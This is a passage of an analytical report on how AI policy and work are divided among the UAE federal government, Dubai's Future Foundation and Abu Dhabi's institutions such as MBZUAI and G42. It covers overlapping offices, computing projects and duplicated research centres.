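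These positions are mostly compatible. Al Olama wants companies to develop AI freely and governments to supervise its use, with stricter supervision where mistakes would do more harm. He thinks national rules are not enough for weapons. His condition about trust is harder to reconcile with the federal plan. When Sheikh Mohammed introduced the plan, he described AI that takes a series of actions "without human intervention" and set a deadline of April 2028. If the systems have not earned enough trust by then, the government will have to either delay the plan or set aside Al Olama's condition. The slogan of the August workshop, "Human leads, AI enables", is closer to Al Olama's view.

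### Faster coordination, or blurred responsibility?

The argument for overlapping offices starts from the fact that no federal AI body can simply order Dubai to follow a federal plan, a limit that comes from the constitutional compromise Simmons describes. Someone with a job in both governments can help them coordinate without any emirate giving up power. If a pilot in Dubai showed that an AI agent could handle trade licences well, Al Olama could bring the idea to his federal Authority right away.

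The federal government makes a related case for putting AI under central direction. In 2026 it renamed the Ministerial Development Council, which Sheikh Mansour chairs, the Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development. The Council reviews the policies and laws that federal bodies propose, to ensure "alignment and faster execution", according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council*. But the Council coordinates only federal bodies, and does so through a formal mandate, so its role doesn't show that personal ties to a Dubai foundation speed anything up.

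The agentic AI project has moved quickly, with a training programme within about a month, a new Authority within two, and a strategy and technical partners by the end of November. But these were all federal decisions backed by the President and the Prime Minister, and they would probably have come just as fast if Al Gergawi had never worked for the Foundation. None of the announcements traces a federal service to one of the Foundation's pilots.

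Inside the federal project, it is fairly clear who is responsible, despite the argument that overlapping offices obscure this. Sheikh Mansour oversees the project, Al Gergawi carries it out and each minister answers for one ministry, a clearer division than in many government technology programmes.

Responsibility is much less clear between the federal government and Dubai. As chairman of the Authority, Al Olama must make sure federal and local projects fit together. As deputy managing director of the Foundation, he helps run some of the local ones. If one of those duplicated a federal project, he would be judging his own work. He could not easily pass the question to an official who serves only one government, because Al Gergawi and Sheikh Hamdan also hold posts in both, and Sheikh Mohammed, above them, is both Prime Minister and ruler of Dubai.

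The more serious difficulty in measuring the Foundation's influence is telling which way it ran. Al Gergawi may have brought lessons from Dubai's AI pilots into the federal plan, or he may have brought federal priorities to the Foundation. The dates are consistent with both, since the Foundation began testing generative AI in Dubai's departments in 2023, well before the federal plan, but launched its accelerator for agentic AI six months after the plan. If a minister changes his mind because of something he saw at a board meeting, there is no record of where the idea came from.

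Some officials hold posts in both the Foundation and the federal government. This shows that the Foundation has access to the people who make federal AI policy, but not that it influences their decisions. Better evidence would be a contract, a joint budget or a Cabinet decision assigning the Foundation a task. The jointly organised AI Retreat of June 2024 is a small example.

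## How is AI work divided between Dubai and Abu Dhabi, and what ties the Foundation to MBZUAI and G42?

Abu Dhabi supplies most of the money, computing power and models for AI in the UAE. It also plans to spend billions of dirhams on government use of AI, which is usually seen as Dubai's role, along with start-ups and events. Research is usually seen as Abu Dhabi's role, but the two emirates differ less in research and start-ups than this account suggests. The Foundation has had a research agreement with MBZUAI since November 2026, but it has no publicly known contract or joint project with G42.

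### Money, computing and models

Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, acting as ruler of Abu Dhabi, set up the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council in January 2024 to direct the emirate's AI policy and investment. He appointed his brother, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, as chairman. Sheikh Tahnoon is also the UAE's national security adviser and the chairman of G42, so offices overlap in Abu Dhabi as they do in Dubai, but different people hold them. The Council's first members included G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, but none of the Foundation's trustees.

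Two months later, G42 and the state investor Mubadala founded MGX, which invests in AI companies and data centres. It has bought stakes in the American developers OpenAI and xAI.

G42 is also building Stargate UAE, a data centre project in Abu Dhabi that it announced in May 2025 with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, SoftBank and Cisco. The partners plan one gigawatt of computing capacity, which needs about as much electricity as a large nuclear reactor produces. They expected the first 200 megawatts in 2026. The campus covers about 26 square kilometres and could eventually hold five gigawatts. G42 needs American export licences for the chips, and in November 2025 the US government allowed it to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 processors.

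| | Abu Dhabi | Dubai |
|---|---|---|
| Public money | Dh13 billion for digital government and AI, 2025–2027 | Dh1 billion endowment fund for the Foundation (2016) |
| Large computing project | Stargate UAE, planned at one gigawatt | du's Dh2 billion data centre with Microsoft |
| Language models | Falcon, Jais, K2 Think | None comparable from the Foundation |
| Research | MBZUAI, Technology Innovation Institute | Dubai Future Labs, branches of British universities |
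| AI in local government | More than 200 AI tools planned by 2027 | More than 100 uses, some still in development (2025) |

One of the two sums of public money is a three-year spending plan and the other is a decade-old endowment. Neither is an emirate's total AI budget. Private investment widens the gap. Microsoft alone invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, about five and a half times the Foundation's endowment fund.

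The gap in computing is even larger. A gigawatt of AI computing costs very roughly $40 billion, including chips. If du's Dh2 billion (about $545 million) also covers chips, it would pay for one or two per cent of Stargate UAE's planned capacity.

Abu Dhabi also clearly leads in developing AI models. The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre, has released its Falcon language models since 2023. G42 and MBZUAI developed Jais, an Arabic and English model, with the American chip company Cerebras, and released the reasoning model K2 Think in 2025. They built the first version of K2 Think on an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, but MBZUAI has also trained models from scratch. The Foundation doesn't appear to have trained a large language model.

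The number of researchers is harder to compare because the two emirates do not seem to publish matching counts. But MBZUAI is an entire university for AI, while Dubai Future Labs is one unit of a foundation that mostly does other things.

### War damage

A war in the region in 2026 made computing capacity in the UAE less certain. Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, said that its two backup and recovery data centres in the UAE "were destroyed" on the first day of the war (Stan, *UAE AI minister*, 2026). Salesforce had to recover what it could and open a backup site abroad.

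Salesforce ran both sites through Amazon. In September, six months after the strikes, Amazon said it could not restore its Bahrain region or one of its UAE zones (a zone is a group of data centres). Amazon's statement is narrower than Benioff's and is better evidence of what is beyond repair, but neither statement was about Stargate UAE.

Al Olama told Benioff that data centres were now "more important than bridges". He said the UAE would change its requirements for them and stop promoting their locations. Secrecy may protect a small site, but it is too late to hide a 26-square-kilometre campus that its owners have already advertised. If the government decides to spread its computing over more sites, Dubai could get a larger share.

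### Exceptions on both sides

The usual account of how the two emirates divide AI work is least accurate about government. In January 2025 Abu Dhabi announced its Dh13 billion digital strategy, under which it aims to have the world's first "AI-native" government by 2027. The strategy is a plan, and a count of tools does not show whether services improve. Most of Dubai's figures have the same limits, so there is no good basis for saying that Dubai's government uses AI while Abu Dhabi only builds it.

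Abu Dhabi also has start-ups. CNTXT AI, founded there in 2024, plans to open facilities in the UAE for collecting robotics data and training robots, according to *Robotics data and training facilities to open in UAE* (Combs, 2026). Dubai's advantage is more in connecting young companies with investors and customers. For example, the Foundation's Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence is working with the South African Artificial Intelligence Association as the Middle East launch partner of a trade and investment hub for AI start-ups in Africa, the Middle East and Europe, according to Dubai Media Office's *Dubai joins South Africa, Europe*.

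Dubai also has some AI research, though it does not match Abu Dhabi. Heriot-Watt University, a Scottish university with a Dubai campus, agreed with Expo City Dubai to create the UAE Robotarium, a centre for robotics and AI. Dubai Media Office's *Expo City Dubai and Heriot-Watt University* presents the centre as a contribution to the National AI Strategy 2031. The Dubai Future Foundation announced that, during Dubai AI Week in 2025, it signed a memorandum on AI and talent with the University of Birmingham, which also has a Dubai campus.

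### The virtual institute and the real university

The federal government knew the whole country was short of researchers. The AI Office noted in the national strategy that 0.19% of the UAE's population worked as full-time researchers in science, technology and innovation, compared with 0.44% in the UK and 0.69% in South Korea. It also wrote that the UAE had not yet established a strong academic tradition.

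The Office's main remedy was a National Virtual AI Institute. It would first survey the country's research, then bring local and foreign experts together through a network of universities, companies and policy specialists. The closest model was Britain's Alan Turing Institute, founded by five universities and a public research council. In its strategy, the UAE Government praises the Turing Institute for coordinating researchers "without the overheads of establishing a new university-scale institution".

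Abu Dhabi established a new university, MBZUAI, which it announced in October 2019, six months after the Cabinet adopted the strategy. The AI Office does not seem to have launched the virtual institute.

The virtual institute would have been much cheaper than a university, but it needed existing researchers to connect, and the UAE had only a small research community. The Alan Turing Institute could draw on Cambridge, Oxford and three other strong universities. The AI Office planned to invite leading professors for short periods and hoped that this would attract others for longer. A university can offer researchers permanent jobs, laboratories and students, and Abu Dhabi had the money to found one.

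MBZUAI has since built some of the international connections that the AI Office wanted from a virtual institute. In October 2025 it began a five-year research programme with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on scientific discovery, "human thriving" and the health of the planet (Park, *MIT Schwarzman College of Computing and MBZUAI launch international collaboration*, 2025). Its Institute of Foundation Models, which develops large general-purpose models, has sites in Abu Dhabi, Paris and Silicon Valley (Middle East AI News, *MBZUAI, MIT launch joint AI research programme*, 2025).

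Abu Dhabi did much to advance one of the federal strategy's objectives, but it founded a new university instead of building the network that the AI Office had planned. The network would have been cheaper and might have helped Dubai more, because Dubai's universities and the Foundation could have joined as partners. Instead, the Foundation had to arrange its own relationship with Abu Dhabi's university.

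### The Foundation's agreement with MBZUAI

The Foundation and MBZUAI signed their collaboration agreement in November 2026. It lasts three years and provides for joint projects in AI, robotics and emerging technologies, according to the Abu Dhabi daily Al Ittihad. TradeArabia's *DFF, MBZUAI sign collaboration agreement* (2026) says the agreement is meant to strengthen scientific and research collaboration.

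This is the strongest known tie between the two institutions because it commits the institutions themselves, not only people who work for both. A published budget, a list of projects or a joint laboratory would make it stronger. The press summaries give its length and subjects but no sum of money.

They do not mention Dubai Future Labs either, although it is the obvious unit for the work because it focuses mainly on robotics. Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed witnesses the signing of 3 new partnerships* reports that in 2022 the Labs signed agreements on robotics and automation with Emirates Airline, the ports company DP World and the airport services company dnata. These partners could give MBZUAI's researchers places to test robots, such as airports and warehouses, and the Labs would in return get access to a much larger group of AI researchers. That would be a sensible division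 of work, but neither side has yet shown results from it.

The Foundation signed several other agreements that week, during its Dubai Future Week. Al Bayan reported that it agreed to work with Dubai's roads authority on research and innovation. It also agreed to work with the bank Emirates NBD on AI skills and signed a cooperation agreement with Dubai's residency directorate. Organisations often want agreements to sign at large events, so the timing is a reason not to read too much into any one of these. The MBZUAI agreement at least has a fixed term, and by November 2029 it should be possible to count the joint papers, prototypes and robots in use.

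Al Olama is an older and weaker tie between the Foundation and MBZUAI. A profile of him from about 2023 by Operation HOPE, an American charity, lists him on MBZUAI's advisory board. MBZUAI's own profile of him lists his Foundation posts but no position at the university. One of the profiles may be out of date. Even if he still has the seat, an advisory board does not normally run a university or approve its spending. No public evidence connects his seat to the 2026 agreement.

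MBZUAI trains federal staff, which is a bigger job than anything it is known to have agreed with the Foundation, but this work ties it to the federal government rather than the Foundation.

### G42 and the Foundation

The Foundation's links to G42 are very weak, with no public sign of a contract, a joint project or a shared board member. Peng Xiao appeared at the Dubai AI Festival in October 2026, but speaking at a conference does not require ongoing work with its hosts. The Dubai International Financial Centre, a business district with its own laws, hosted the festival's 2025 edition as part of the Foundation's Dubai AI Week, so the festival is not clearly the Foundation's own event.

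The Foundation is indirectly connected to G42 through MBZUAI. Peng Xiao was one of the university's first trustees, and G42 has helped to develop several of its models. The Foundation's joint projects with MBZUAI might therefore use G42's technology or computers.

The Foundation chose IBM as its partner for the sovereign cloud centre it planned in 2025, although G42's subsidiary Core42 also offers sovereign cloud services. A Dubai body may want a second supplier, or IBM may have made a better offer, so the choice need not be a sign of hostility. G42 also has a presence in Dubai through its data centre company, Khazna. Some contracts never become public, so G42 may do more for Dubai's government than is known, but there is no evidence that it is a partner of the Foundation.

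### Three centres for one Forum

The clearest case of possible duplication involves the World Economic Forum, the Swiss organisation that holds the annual Davos meeting. The Forum has a network of "Centres for the Fourth Industrial Revolution", where governments and companies work together to write and test policies for new technology. The Foundation and the Forum opened the UAE's first centre in 2019. Al Olama and Belhoul attended the opening, according to Gulf News' *UAE inaugurates Centre for Fourth Industrial Revolution*.

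In January 2026 the Forum agreed to add two centres in Abu Dhabi. MBZUAI hosts the Centre for Intelligent Future, and the Technology Innovation Institute hosts the Centre for Frontier Technologies. The MBZUAI agreement lasts three years and is renewable, according to Dubai Media Office's *MBZUAI, WEF announce cooperation agreement*. The agreement includes joint research reports, events, and places for the centre's staff in the Forum's fellowship programmes.

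The Dubai centre remained alongside the new ones. Aletihad's *Abu Dhabi emerges as key hub in global C4IR network* (2026) reports that the UAE has three centres, including Dubai's. The Forum still listed the Dubai centre as a collaboration with the Foundation in July 2026.

Some evidence also suggests that the Dubai centre has been active. The World Economic Forum's *4IR Network 2024 2025 Impact Report* (2026) mentions an AI fellowship programme linking the UAE, Malaysia and Rwanda. The UAE partner was presumably the Dubai centre, because the report covers the years before the Abu Dhabi centres existed.

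The Dubai and MBZUAI centres' work overlaps. The Foundation's centre in Dubai works on blockchain, AI and precision medicine. Its AI projects include trials of responsible AI in government and guidelines for young people's use of AI, according to the Dubai Future Foundation's *The Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution UAE*. MBZUAI's centre also covers AI governance and adoption, along with research and infrastructure. A company with an idea for an AI policy trial could reasonably take it to either.

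The second Abu Dhabi centre has less in common with Dubai's. It concentrates on quantum computing, robotics, propulsion and space, but also plans technology pilots and regulatory sandboxes (trials under relaxed or special rules), according to Dubai Media Office's *Technology Innovation Institute, WEF announce ‘Abu Dhabi Centre for Frontier Technologies’*. Such pilots are also one of the Foundation's specialities.

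Mohammad Al Gergawi, the Foundation's deputy chairman, attended both Abu Dhabi signings. The official notices listed his federal post and his seat on the Forum's Leadership Council, but not his position at the Foundation. His presence doesn't prove that the Foundation helped to plan the centres, but it makes it unlikely that Abu Dhabi was taking over, against Dubai's wishes, a role that Dubai had held since 2019.

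The Forum's own choices are a better explanation. It has recently opened several centres at research institutions, including the University of Pretoria and Imperial College London, and given its newer centres narrower themes. MBZUAI and the Technology Innovation Institute fit that pattern better than the Foundation does.

### Partners or rivals?

MBZUAI, the Technology Innovation Institute, Dubai Future Labs and the Robotarium all have an interest in robotics, which could become either the best example of cooperation between the emirates or the most crowded field. The November agreement gives two of the four a reason to plan their work together. Without such planning, the emirates could pay for similar laboratories and compete for the same few specialists.

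Duplication is more expensive in government services, where Dubai, Abu Dhabi and the federal government each have their own AI programme. Some separation is reasonable, because the three governments have different databases, laws and responsibilities. But all of them handle applications, answer questions and check documents, so they could share many tools. Separate programmes could be useful as experiments if each government published how long a task took before and after it introduced AI, how many mistakes the system made and what it cost.
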